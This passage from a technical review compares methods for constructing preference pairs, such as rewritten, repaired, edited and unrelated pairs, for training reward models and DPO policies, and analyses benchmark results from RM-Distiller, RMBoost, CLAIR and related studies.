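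Accuracy remained lowest on the length cases, at 17.7 percent with GPT-4o as the teacher and 29.4 percent with Qwen3-14B. Repairs that add text could cause this, but so could the unrelated pairs in the training set or the teacher's own scores. When Zhou and colleagues had the teachers judge the length cases themselves, GPT-4o got 44.1 percent right and Qwen3-14B got 47.1 percent. Park and colleagues had measured 91.2 percent for GPT-4o on the same cases, so a teacher's length bias seems to depend heavily on the prompt or the model version. The prompt Zhou and colleagues use to label unrelated pairs also asks the teacher to rate the level of detail, which encourages it to prefer longer answers.

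Zhou and colleagues report these results only for the full method, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from the repaired pairs.

### Tests built like the training data

A reward model can also score higher on a benchmark because its training pairs and the test items were made in similar ways. Park and colleagues saw this with their judge models. They made some of their training pairs by having GPT-4 answer a slightly different question from the user's, a method borrowed from part of the LLMBar benchmark. Leaving those pairs out lowered accuracy on LLMBar from 81.4 to 67.2 percent, but by less than half a point on two other benchmarks. Leaving out the pairs with deliberate errors lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks by between 3 and 6 points, which is better evidence that those pairs taught a general skill.

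RM-Bench overlaps with matched training pairs less than its best-known examples suggest, because only its chat items contain errors that GPT-4o inserted into good responses. For each mathematics and code problem, Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety items pair refusals with separately written answers. The chat items make up only 129 of the 1,327 items, or about 10 percent, but they determine a quarter of the average score because the four subjects count equally.

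GPT-4o's style is little help in finding the right response in RM-Bench, except in the safety items where an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers. RM-Distiller trains on pairs in which the edited response is always chosen, but in RM-Bench's chat items the response damaged by editing is rejected, so a simple preference for edited text would hurt performance there. Practice in comparing nearly identical texts could help, and this is partly the skill that RM-Bench should measure. Zhou and colleagues report RM-Bench results by difficulty, not by subject, so their gain could be spread across the benchmark or concentrated in the chat items.

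Habibullah and colleagues measured how large such an effect can be in mathematics retrieval, where the task is to find a document that states the same problem as a query. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the matching documents and the near-misses in the benchmark, MathNet-Retrieve, using a published prompt.

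The researchers trained copies of one small embedding model on 6,145 examples each. A computer algebra program made and checked one training set without a language model. Qwen3-32B made another using the benchmark's own prompt. A reference set combined rewrites that Qwen made using an unrelated prompt with wrong answers from the algebra program. The figures are the percentage of queries for which the right document ranked first. For the trained models, they are averages over eight runs.

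| Test | Untrained | Algebra program | Unrelated prompt | Benchmark's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, easy level | 8.3 | 17.1 | 46.9 | 62.4 |
| Same problem printed in two languages | 84.7 | 56.5 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| Same problem reprinted in one language | 62.4 | 51.3 | 39.2 | 46.3 |

The model trained with the benchmark's prompt scored 45 points higher on the benchmark than the model trained on the algebra set. Its lead was under 10 points on problems that people had printed in two languages, and it had no measurable lead on single-language reprints. All three trained models did worse than the untrained one on both of these sets of real duplicates.

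Half to two thirds of the 45-point gain came from training on text written by a language model, regardless of the prompt. Paraphrases made by machine-translating text into another language and back recovered less than 2 points, so rewording alone does not explain the gain. The remaining 15 to 25 points appeared only with the benchmark's own prompt and disappeared on the two-language duplicates.

The effect is probably not the same size for reward models. An embedding model learns which texts mean the same thing, and its right answers here were heavy rewrites, while a matched pair for a reward model differs by a small edit. RM-Bench also has GPT-4o's style on both sides of most comparisons, while MathNet-Retrieve doesn't balance style in the same way. But testing a reward model on a different teacher's text still doesn't rule out the effect. Here, Qwen wrote the training pairs and Gemini wrote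 the test, and the gain was still mostly specific to the way both had produced their text.

Training on pairs built like a test's can also produce real gains. Habibullah and colleagues reconstructed the unpublished procedure behind MELD, a test of equivalent mathematical statements, and trained on pairs made that way. The MELD score rose by 27 points, and retrieval of the human-made two-language duplicates rose from 84.7 to 90.7 percent. They concluded that the model had mostly learned the task. Without those duplicates, the results on MELD and MathNet-Retrieve would have looked alike, so they advise benchmark builders to keep a subset that no language model has touched.

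A test can also make the trace useless as a clue to the right response, even when language models write everything. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives each item four responses in different styles and four prompts, each calling for a different response. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise wording, while a casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that scored responses without using the prompt would pick the right one 25 percent of the time. The best of 24 tested configurations reached 49.27 percent. Because the prompts ask for a style, the benchmark measures whether a reward model picks the response in the requested style, not whether it detects a changed fact.

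## Reward models trained on rewritten and on unrelated pairs

A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one on matched pairs and one on unrelated pairs, and keep everything else equal, including the prompts, the number of pairs, the teacher, the loss and the rate of label errors. More data usually raises accuracy with either kind of pair, and a set with cleaner labels can produce a more accurate model even if its pairs are poorly matched.

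A teacher that rewrites responses also contributes more than one that only picks the better response, because its rewrites contain facts and phrasing that the original models may not have been able to produce. Another training set could pair each rejected response with a fresh answer from the teacher to separate this contribution from the effect of editing. The chosen response would then have the teacher's knowledge but share little text with the rejected one.

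The published experiments on reward models fall short of this standard in different ways. For example, reward models trained with Crome did better than those trained on the original pairs, but they had about 3.5 times as much data. Some results are still informative because the uncontrolled differences can't easily explain them.

### Adding repaired pairs to unrelated ones

Zhou and colleagues built RM-Distiller in steps, which shows roughly how much the repaired pairs contributed. They drew 10,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the reward model, and used GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B as the teacher. They began with Bradley–Terry training on unrelated pairs, switched to the squared loss that trains the model to match the teacher's margin, and then added the repaired pairs. In the last step, the reward model also learned to predict the teacher's answers word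 by word, which should help it keep its general knowledge of language. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Teacher | Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Unrelated pairs, Bradley–Terry loss | 70.3 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | Unrelated pairs, squared loss | 72.7 | 90.9 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 57.3 |
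| GPT-4o | Repaired pairs added | 76.8 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 34.6 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | Word prediction added | 79.5 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Unrelated pairs, Bradley–Terry loss | 71.8 | 89.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Unrelated pairs, squared loss | 75.7 | 89.6 | 63.4 | 25.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Repaired pairs added | 78.7 | 88.8 | 65.4 | 30.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Word prediction added | 80.2 | 87.2 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 62.7 |

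The repaired pairs raised the RewardBench average by 4.1 points with GPT-4o as the teacher and by 3.0 with Qwen3-14B, less than half of the full method's gain in each case. On RM-Bench, they added 1.5 and 2.0 points, about a third of the full method's gain.

With GPT-4o as the teacher, RM-Bench accuracy rose by 15.6 points in the hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and fell by 11.1 points in the easy setting, where the right answer does. These changes largely cancel out in the average. In the normal setting, where both answers have the same style, accuracy stayed at about 62 percent. The repaired pairs therefore made this model rely less on style without making it better at recognizing the right answer. Its hard score of 34.6 percent is still well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

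With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the reward model's reliance on style fell less, but it got slightly better at judging content. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points in the hard setting and 2.0 in the normal setting, and fell by 0.8 in the easy one.

The gains on RewardBench also differed by category between the two teachers. With GPT-4o, the repaired pairs raised Reasoning by 9.9 points and Chat-Hard by 2.4. With Qwen3-14B, they raised Chat-Hard by 9.8 points and lowered Reasoning by 0.6. Only Safety improved by a similar amount with both teachers, just over 4 points. Zhou and colleagues report one result per setting and don't report how much results varied between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

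### More data or better pairs

RM-Distiller keeps the unrelated pairs and could add one repaired pair per prompt, so the training set could have nearly doubled. Training used each pair once, so more pairs also meant more training steps.

A separate experiment with only 1,000 prompts gives a rough estimate of the effect of extra data alone. With GPT-4o as the teacher, plain Bradley–Terry training on unrelated pairs scored 50.3 percent on RewardBench with 1,000 prompts and 70.3 percent with 10,000. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added 6 points on average. The table compares this estimate with the effect of adding repaired pairs.

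| Teacher | Change to the training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Doubling the unrelated pairs (estimate) | +6.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Adding repaired pairs | +4.1 | −11.1 | −0.1 | +15.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Doubling the unrelated pairs (estimate) | +2.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Adding repaired pairs | +3.0 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +5.0 |

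These estimates are probably too high for a dataset that already has 10,000 pairs, because adding data usually helps less as a dataset grows. They also come from training with a different loss. Even so, extra data could account for much of the improvement on RewardBench. It doesn't explain the results in the other two settings well. In the hard setting, adding repaired pairs raised accuracy far more than doubling the data would. In the easy setting, adding unrelated pairs raised accuracy, while adding repaired pairs lowered it. This pattern is the experiment's best evidence that shared text within a pair makes a reward model rely less on style.

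Two further controls would have answered more questions and required only some extra scoring. Four models had answered every prompt, which allows six unrelated pairs per prompt, but the method used only one. Zhou and colleagues could have added another of these pairs instead of the repaired one, which would have kept the training set the same size. The teacher had also written its own answer to every prompt, so they could have paired that answer with the rejected response to measure the benefit of the teacher's text without editing.

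The experiment also doesn't show how repaired pairs work with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, because Zhou and colleagues added them only after switching to the squared loss. Repairs that the teacher scored without context barely changed the RewardBench result, so the choice of scores mattered too. The reward model is small and both teachers are old by 2026 standards. The effect could be smaller today, because a larger reward model might already detect the errors that the repairs correct, or larger, because a newer teacher might repair responses more accurately.

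### Small datasets, existing labels and reinforcement learning

The full RM-Distiller method did especially well in the 1,000-prompt experiment. With GPT-4o as the teacher, it scored 76.1 percent on RewardBench, compared with 50.3 percent for plain training. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the scores were 76.4 and 64.6 percent. Both RM-Distiller scores were also higher than those from plain training with 10,000 prompts.

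These gains come from the whole method, including the new loss and the word prediction task. The plain model may also have trained too little to learn much. At 16 pairs per step, 1,000 pairs allow only about 63 steps, and its score of 50.3 percent is about what guessing would give. The teacher's own answers provide a training signal for every word, which is particularly useful when there are few labels.

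RM-Distiller helped less with style when the original pairs were better. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the response pairs and labels of the existing dataset and removed pairs where the teacher disagreed with the label. They compared their method with several others, including a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that asks the chosen response to win by the teacher's margin:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − margin)

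This version uses the teacher's scores but none of its rewrites.

| Training on pairs with existing labels | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.8 | 71.3 | 81.7 | 64.5 | 43.2 |
| Bradley–Terry with GPT-4o's margins | 78.6 | 70.8 | 80.3 | 66.8 | 48.2 |
| RM-Distiller with GPT-4o | 83.6 | 64.3 | 87.0 | 68.9 | 42.0 |
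| Bradley–Terry with Qwen3-14B's margins | 79.9 | 72.8 | 81.0 | 67.8 | 49.1 |
| RM-Distiller with Qwen3-14B | 84.5 | 69.7 | 89.5 | 69.3 | 40.5 |

RM-Distiller has the best RewardBench averages in the table, mostly because the Reasoning score rose from 60.0 percent with plain training to 86.9 with GPT-4o and 91.3 with Qwen3-14B. But it did slightly worse than plain training in the hard setting and on Chat-Hard, the two measures where the wrong answer is superficially attractive. Using the teacher's margins without rewriting scored 6 to 9 points higher than RM-Distiller in the hard setting.

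One explanation is that style and quality were less correlated in the existing pairs. Plain training on them already gave a much higher hard score than training on AI-labelled pairs, so the repairs had less bias to correct. The repairs may also have added bias by making responses longer. Zhou and colleagues did not test the parts of the method separately on this dataset, so the repaired pairs may not be responsible for the lower hard scores.

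The full method also improved reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with three algorithms on two sets of prompts, using reward models trained with GPT-4o as the teacher. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.9 percent to between 13.8 and 18.3 percent with the plain reward model, and to between 16.2 and 20.5 percent with RM-Distiller's. The win rate was higher with RM-Distiller in all six comparisons, by 1.9 to 2.7 points. Policies trained with RM-Distiller wrote longer responses in three comparisons and shorter ones in the other three, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

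GPT-4o both taught the two reward models and judged these responses. RM-Distiller's model had also learned from GPT-4o's writing, so its policies may have gained by moving closer to the judge's own style. In a smaller test on customer service for an online shop, five human experts rated responses to 1,000 test cases from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 before reinforcement learning, 3.4 with the plain reward model and 3.5 with RM-Distiller's. Zhou and colleagues call this a large margin, but most of the improvement came with the plain model.

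### RMBoost against other ways of making pairs

In the 2024 RMBoost experiments, Shen and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-L to make preference pairs with four methods and trained four small reward models on each method's pairs. Later studies lack this comparison.

RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is the usual method for labelling pairs with AI. West-of-N pairs the best and worst responses from a larger pool. RLCD and RMBoost both set the label when they construct the pair. They differ mainly in that RLCD requests a good and a bad response separately, while in RMBoost one response is a rewrite of the other.

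The table averages accuracy over the four reward models. The test pairs come from the same three datasets as the prompts. For the last three columns, Shen and colleagues mixed the generated pairs with each dataset's original pairs.

| Method | Questions, alone | UltraFeedback, alone | Summaries, alone | Questions, mixed | UltraFeedback, mixed | Summaries, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 56.2 | 68.5 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 84.4 | 72.9 |
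| West-of-N | 58.4 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 89.5 | 74.2 |
| RLCD | 59.6 | 75.0 | 69.2 | 65.4 | 90.9 | 75.4 |
| RMBoost | 60.7 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 91.5 | 76.1 |

RMBoost has the highest average in every column, leading RLAIF by 2.8 to 7.1 points. RLCD does no rewriting but achieves most of that lead. When the generated pairs are used alone, RLCD beats RLAIF by 6.5 points on UltraFeedback, compared with 6.7 for RMBoost, and by 2.7 points on summaries, compared with 2.8. On these two tests, constructing the label seems to have mattered much more than rewriting a response. The best evidence for rewriting comes from the question-answering data, where RMBoost leads RLCD by 2.8 points in the mixed setting.

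Some of the smaller differences come from very few test pairs. Every accuracy for Gemini-Nano-1, one of the four reward models, is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each figure is based on 256 test pairs. If so, RMBoost's lead over RLCD when that model is trained only on generated pairs is two or three test pairs per dataset. With Gemini-Nano-2, RLCD was slightly ahead on all three datasets.

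The instructions to the teacher also mattered. When Shen and colleagues replaced the list of quality aspects with general words such as "good" and "bad", Gemini-Nano-1's accuracy in the mixed setting fell from 68.0 to 63.7 percent on questions, from 90.2 to 88.3 on UltraFeedback, and from 77.3 to 75.8 on summaries. All three results are slightly below those of RLCD, whose prompts described quality aspects. This comparison therefore puts RMBoost at a disadvantage, but it shows that rewriting a response helps little if the teacher isn't told what to change.

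RMBoost was most useful as an addition to existing data. On UltraFeedback, training on the original pairs alone gave an average of 87.4 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for RMBoost pairs alone. Mixing the two gave 91.5 percent, although much of that gain came from Gemini-Nano-1, which improved by 10.5 points while the other models improved by 1 to 3. Adding RLAIF pairs instead lowered the average to 84.4 percent. In a pilot study on questions, however, mixing in seven generated pairs for every original one made the reward model worse.

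### Why RMBoost did worse as a baseline

Zhou and colleagues tested RMBoost as a competitor to RM-Distiller, and one of their four RewardBench comparisons seemed to contradict the original RMBoost study. With GPT-4o as the teacher and no existing labels, RMBoost scored 67.3 percent, while plain training on unrelated pairs scored 70.3. RMBoost scored higher in the other three comparisons. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher and no existing labels, it scored 75.2 percent, compared with 71.8 for plain training. With existing labels, it scored 80.3 and 81.7 with the two teachers, compared with 73.8 for plain training.

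Zhou and colleagues tested a variant in which the teacher improves or degrades its own answers. When GPT-4o tries to improve its own answer, there may be little left to improve, and the label may be wrong. Shen and colleagues had a judge filter out such pairs, but Zhou and colleagues mention no such check. Zhou and colleagues also used the same list of quality aspects for every prompt, while Shen and colleagues tailored theirs to each dataset and gave the teacher reference material for questions.

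Training only on a strong model's own answers may also prepare a reward model poorly for RewardBench, where many of the responses come from other models. The unrelated pairs in this experiment came from four models, so they covered a wider range of styles and mistakes. In the original study, PaLM 2-L appears to have written both responses in each RLAIF pair. That would have made the responses more alike and the pairs harder to label correctly, so RMBoost was compared with a weaker baseline.

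These differences could explain a 3-point gap, but so could chance, since there is only one run per method. On the hard setting of RM-Bench with no existing labels, RMBoost did better than plain training with both teachers, scoring 17.6 percent against 13.6 with GPT-4o and 25.9 against 19.8 with Qwen3-14B. That agrees with the effect of RM-Distiller's repaired pairs, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from the RewardBench figure alone.

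### Edited image captions

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to score text about images. They used captions from the web as the preferred responses and made the rejected versions with simple rules: changing colours, numbers and spatial words, shuffling sentences, or attaching the end of another caption. One edit, for example, changes only the colour of a fence beside two horses, from red to blue. The edits don't carry a teacher's style because no teacher model wrote them.

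For comparison, they paired each caption with one written for a different image. They trained all the parameters of a 2-billion-parameter model on each kind of pair and tested it on Multimodal RewardBench. The model scored 58.2 percent after training on edited captions and 55.9 percent after training on captions from other images. Before training, the model judged responses by the probability it assigned them and scored 56.3 percent. The model trained on other images' captions ranked 99 percent of its training pairs correctly, so its low score was not due to a failure to learn them.

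Li and colleagues explain the failure with a short calculation. Suppose 90 percent of the captions about any topic are accurate. With captions from other images as the rejected responses, the ideal score for a caption is

score = log [P(caption given this image) / P(caption for any image)]

Both probabilities contain the same factor of 0.9 for an accurate caption, or 0.1 for an inaccurate one. This factor cancels, so the score depends only on whether the caption's topic fits the image. But when an edit keeps the topic and reverses the accuracy, the original is the accurate version 90 percent of the time, so the ideal gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in favour of the accurate caption. A reward model reaches the same gap when 10 percent of its labels are wrong.

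The measured advantage of edited captions is less general than the theory suggests. One test category, on bias, mostly measures the model's preference for long or short responses. The model trained on edits scored 45.1 percent there, and the one trained on other images' captions scored 22.4 percent. Judging from how the study's other category scores combine, this category makes up about a tenth of the test, enough to account for the whole 2.3-point difference in overall score. The drop below the untrained model was only 0.4 points in a single run.

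A test on generated images gives somewhat better support. Li and colleagues edited the prompt for an image generator and produced both images from the same random starting point, so that they differed mainly in the edited detail. Training on these pairs gave 56.0 percent agreement with the benchmark's labels, compared with 52.7 percent for training on images from unrelated prompts. The latter is about the same as the 53.2 percent that always choosing the more common label would give.

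Both responses in an unrelated pair normally answer the same prompt, so a caption from another image also doesn't fit the usual meaning. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to this meaning, Li and colleagues trained a small scoring layer on top of an otherwise unchanged model. The chosen response was a human caption, and the rejected one was the policy's own caption for the same image. This scoring layer scored 36.0 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, while one trained on the policy's captions and edited versions of them scored 68.9 percent.

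The difference is very large for the same model and nearly the same recipe. But the unrelated pairs had an extreme flaw, because a person had written every chosen response and a model every rejected one. The scoring layer learned to tell human writing from model writing, which was useless on a benchmark where models wrote both responses. Unrelated pairs with a mix of authors among both the chosen and the rejected responses would not have this flaw.

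RLAIF-V, a public collection of AI-labelled answers to questions about images, is a stronger baseline. The next table compares 15,000 of its pairs with 15,000 edited captions. The middle column covers the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that Li and colleagues consider informative. The last column covers another test, VL-RewardBench, without the items that overlap with RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Parameters trained | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench, without overlap |
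|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word changed | Scoring layer only | 57.4 | 74.7 |
| RLAIF-V | Scoring layer only | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Scoring layer and language model | 61.3 | 72.7 |

Edited captions gave better results than RLAIF-V when only the scoring layer was trained, although they were longer and supplied more than twice as much text. When the language model was trained as well, RLAIF-V did better on one benchmark and nearly as well on the other. A scoring layer alone may need clean contrasts because it can't learn new features, while a fully trained model can learn more from complicated ones. Reward model training usually changes the whole model, so the results with a fixed language model may overstate the value of editing.

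### The case for unrelated pairs

Unrelated pairs differ in ways that nobody thought to include in the rewrites, such as humour, choice of example or how well an answer fits what the user already knows.

The choice of edits can change what a reward model learns with little effect on its overall score. Li and colleagues trained two scoring layers on different subsets of their edited captions. The first was trained on edits that CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, could detect, and the second on edits that it could not. They scored 60.3 and 59.7 percent on the five informative categories of one benchmark. In other tests, the first was 6.4 points better at spotting invented details, and the second was 6.6 points better at judging reasoning.

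Research on mathematics tutoring suggests that the two kinds of pair complement each other. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, had a language model improve or damage tutors' replies to students so that, for example, a reply made the next step clearer or failed to address the student's misunderstanding. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on these edits alone, agreed with human preferences on 69 percent of test pairs. A model also trained on pairs of separately written replies, ranked by a weighted sum of human ratings, reached 74 percent. That model used selected groups of edits, so the extra pairs may not account for all of the gain.

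The same project also shows that constructed labels are useful when language models are unreliable judges. Petukhova and Kochmar asked three commercial language models to choose the better of two tutor replies, and even the models' combined vote agreed with people on only 67 percent of 337 pairs. If those models had labeled unrelated pairs, about a third of the labels would have been wrong.

Unrelated pairs also resemble the answers a reward model ranks in use. In best-of-N sampling, it ranks several complete answers from one policy, not an answer and a corrected copy. Li and colleagues tested this setting with 16 captions per image. They measured how often the selected caption mentioned an object not in the image, and averaged the rate over two policies and two sets of prompts.

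| How the caption was selected | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| The policy's single most probable caption | 37% |
| Highest score from a model trained on edited captions | 40% |
| Highest score from a model trained on the policy's own captions | 32% |
| Best possible choice from the 16 | 8% |

The training pairs for the third row came from the policy's own answers. A program checked them for mentions of absent objects or wrong final answers and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. Models trained on edited captions ranked an original above a copy with one planted error at least 93 percent of the time, but they could not tell which of 16 complete captions was the most truthful. The model trained on the policy's answers was better at choosing among complete captions but scored lower on VL-RewardBench, with 61.5 percent compared to 67.9 percent for an edit-trained model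 of the same size.

The comparison favours the policy's own answers in one respect, because the program that labelled the caption pairs used the same measure of absent objects as the test. On caption prompts it had not trained on, the model still improved on the policy's most probable caption by 4.1 points. On questions with definite answers, it was no better at selecting answers than an edit-trained model. Liu and colleagues found that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with policy performance, but the caption results are a reason to also test a reward model on its own policy's answers.

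Unrelated pairs are usually cheaper to make. Once several models have answered a prompt, the teacher only writes two scores. A repair in RM-Distiller also requires the teacher's own answer, an explanation, a rewritten response and another score. RMBoost used about 30 percent more tokens than RLCD. At April 2024 prices, making RMBoost's pairs with GPT-4 cost $41 for the question-answering data and $149 for the summaries, which is little for a research project. The cost matters more at the scale of Skywork-Reward-V2, which trained on 26 million pairs. Editing one response in every pair would cost about $364,000 at the bridging repairs' price of 1.4 cents each.

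Rule-based edits avoid that expense. Li and colleagues made 22,000 caption pairs in 10 seconds on a single processor core. But a rule has to find the words to change, which is easy for colours and numbers and much harder for a weak argument or an unhelpful explanation.

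## Evidence from training policies directly on edited pairs

Several detailed experiments with edited pairs trained a policy directly, without a reward model. They are relevant because DPO uses the same pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss. Only the score differs. DPO scores a response y by how much training has changed its probability:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the policy's current probability of writing the response, π_ref(y) is the response's probability under the fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training can raise this score only by making the policy more likely to write the response.

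That difference affects what the model learns. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of scorer on UltraFeedback from the same six language models. DPO-style scores were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but as accurate or better on mathematics and code. They depend more on the exact tokens, so raising one response's score can lower the score of another response that means the same. This is a particular concern for edited pairs, which differ in only a few tokens.

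Ranking responses and writing them are also separate skills. In one test, Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model's DPO-style score was higher for the valid route in 99.3 percent of test pairs, but the model never wrote a valid route itself. Policy benchmarks measure writing, so they are weak evidence of how well a reward model trained on the same pairs would rank responses.

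### CLAIR with four datasets and five losses

For CLAIR, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of the four sets of pairs described earlier, which were built from the same UltraFeedback prompts. In the CLAIR set, GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's answers. In another set, it ranked the two Llama answers in each pair. In the set with answers from other models, about 80 percent of the chosen answers come from models weaker than Llama. The control set, "stronger preferred", pairs Llama's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch.

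They crossed these sets with five losses, two of which they designed themselves. DPO only widens the gap between two scores, without specifying whether the chosen response should become more probable. Suppose the chosen answers deserve 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, but the policy already writes answers worth 9. Making the chosen answers more probable would then make the policy worse. Anchored losses give each response its own direction:

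APO-zero loss = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected))

APO-down loss = σ(r(chosen)) − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers the probability of the rejected one. It suits data whose chosen responses are better than the policy's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more, and suits data whose chosen responses are worse than the policy's. The other losses are DPO, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and KTO-pair, which compares each response's score with the policy's overall drift from the reference model.

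MixEval-Hard, the main test, consists of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45 percent, 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo. The table gives each run's change in points on the June 2024 version of the test, using the best of the run's 18 checkpoints.

| Training pairs | DPO | KTO-pair | Imitation | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
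| Two answers from Llama | +4.00 | +2.45 | +0.65 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Answers from other models | +1.10 | −1.00 | −1.95 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh GPT-4-turbo answer | −5.00 | −1.20 | +2.45 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The imitation column contains at least one error. For answers from other models, it lists the best checkpoint as worse than the average of all 18, which is impossible.

CLAIR with APO-zero gave the largest gain, 7.65 points, and closed 45 percent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo also wrote the chosen answers in the control set, but it wrote them fresh instead of revising Llama's answers, and training on that set with APO-zero lowered the score by 1.70 points. When the model was trained only to imitate the chosen answers, the fresh ones worked better, adding 5.05 points on the August 2024 version of the test, compared with 2.70 for the revisions. The revisions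 therefore helped because of how they contrasted with Llama's answers.

CLAIR's lead over pairs of Llama answers is less certain. The best results differ by 3.0 points on the June version but only 0.6 on the August one. Averaged over all checkpoints, which avoids picking a lucky one, the lead is 1.3 points on both. The two answers in a Llama pair share nearly as much text as those in a CLAIR pair, so GPT-4-turbo's corrections probably explain more of this lead than the similarity between paired answers does. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, pairs of Llama answers did better, with a best gain of 7.63 points against 5.08 for CLAIR.

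The choice of loss mattered as much as the choice of pairs. With DPO, training on CLAIR pairs barely raised the score on the June test, while training on pairs of Llama answers raised it by 4 points. A developer who had tried only DPO would have concluded from that test that revision hurts performance.

### Bridging with and without a new loss

Jiang and colleagues combined repaired pairs with extra weight on the changed tokens, and also tested each part separately. The next table gives accuracy for questions and mathematics, length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-8B's plain win rates on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended instructions.

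| Pairs | Extra token weights | Questions | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, Llama | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 17.6 |
| Original | Yes | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 17.9 |
| Repaired | No | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| Repaired | Yes | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 18.1 |

Training on the repaired pairs with an unchanged DPO loss raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions and 0.8 points on mathematics. Llama's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 4.6 points, but its uncorrected win rate fell from 14.8 to 14.4 percent, because the policy had learned to write shorter answers that won about as often. Llama3-70B-Instruct worked nearly as well as GPT-4 as the teacher, so the gains did not depend on using the strongest available teacher.

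Shared text alone did not improve results. In a control, the policy received the opening of a chosen response and wrote its own continuation, and the result became the rejected response. Training on these pairs gave 60.9 percent on questions, 47.8 on mathematics and 15.2 on AlpacaEval 2, all slightly below the scores from the original pairs. This method kept the opening the same but did not control how the endings differed.

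Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy on each of their six groups of pairs, sorted by edit distance. With the original pairs, the closest group gave the lowest win rate, 7.7 percent, and the third-closest gave the highest, 10.5 percent. Repair raised the win rate in every group, but the fourth group still beat the closest one, by 14.3 to 10.8 percent. The groups contain different prompts, so edit distance may not be the cause of these differences.

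As reported earlier, repairing the rejected response worked better than degrading the chosen one. The experiment used the extra token weights, so the fair baseline is the original pairs with the same weights. Compared with that baseline, repair with a reference gained 2.6 points on questions, 0.8 on mathematics and 4.7 on instructions. Degradation with a reference gained 2.1 points on questions, lost 0.1 on mathematics and gained 1.2 on instructions.

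Switching to a different loss removed much of the benefit. With SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model, the full bridging method raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.3 percent with the original pairs to 21.9. The method still added 2.5 points on questions.

Jiang and colleagues also used the trained policies to score responses, which comes closest to testing a reward model. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the policy trained with the full method ranked 73.6 percent correctly, compared with 72.2 percent for the DPO policy. This 1.4-point gain is about the same as the full method's gain on mathematics but well below its gains on questions and AlpacaEval 2.

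### Rewriting one marked span at a time

Both of those projects used a separate model as the editor. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) instead had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its own responses. Human annotators first highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages from left to right, one per step, and an edit-distance check rejected sequences that changed more than one passage at a time. The 277 annotated responses produced 1,303 steps, each of which gives a pair with the newer version as the chosen response.

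Marking passages took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of responses with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only chose the better one.

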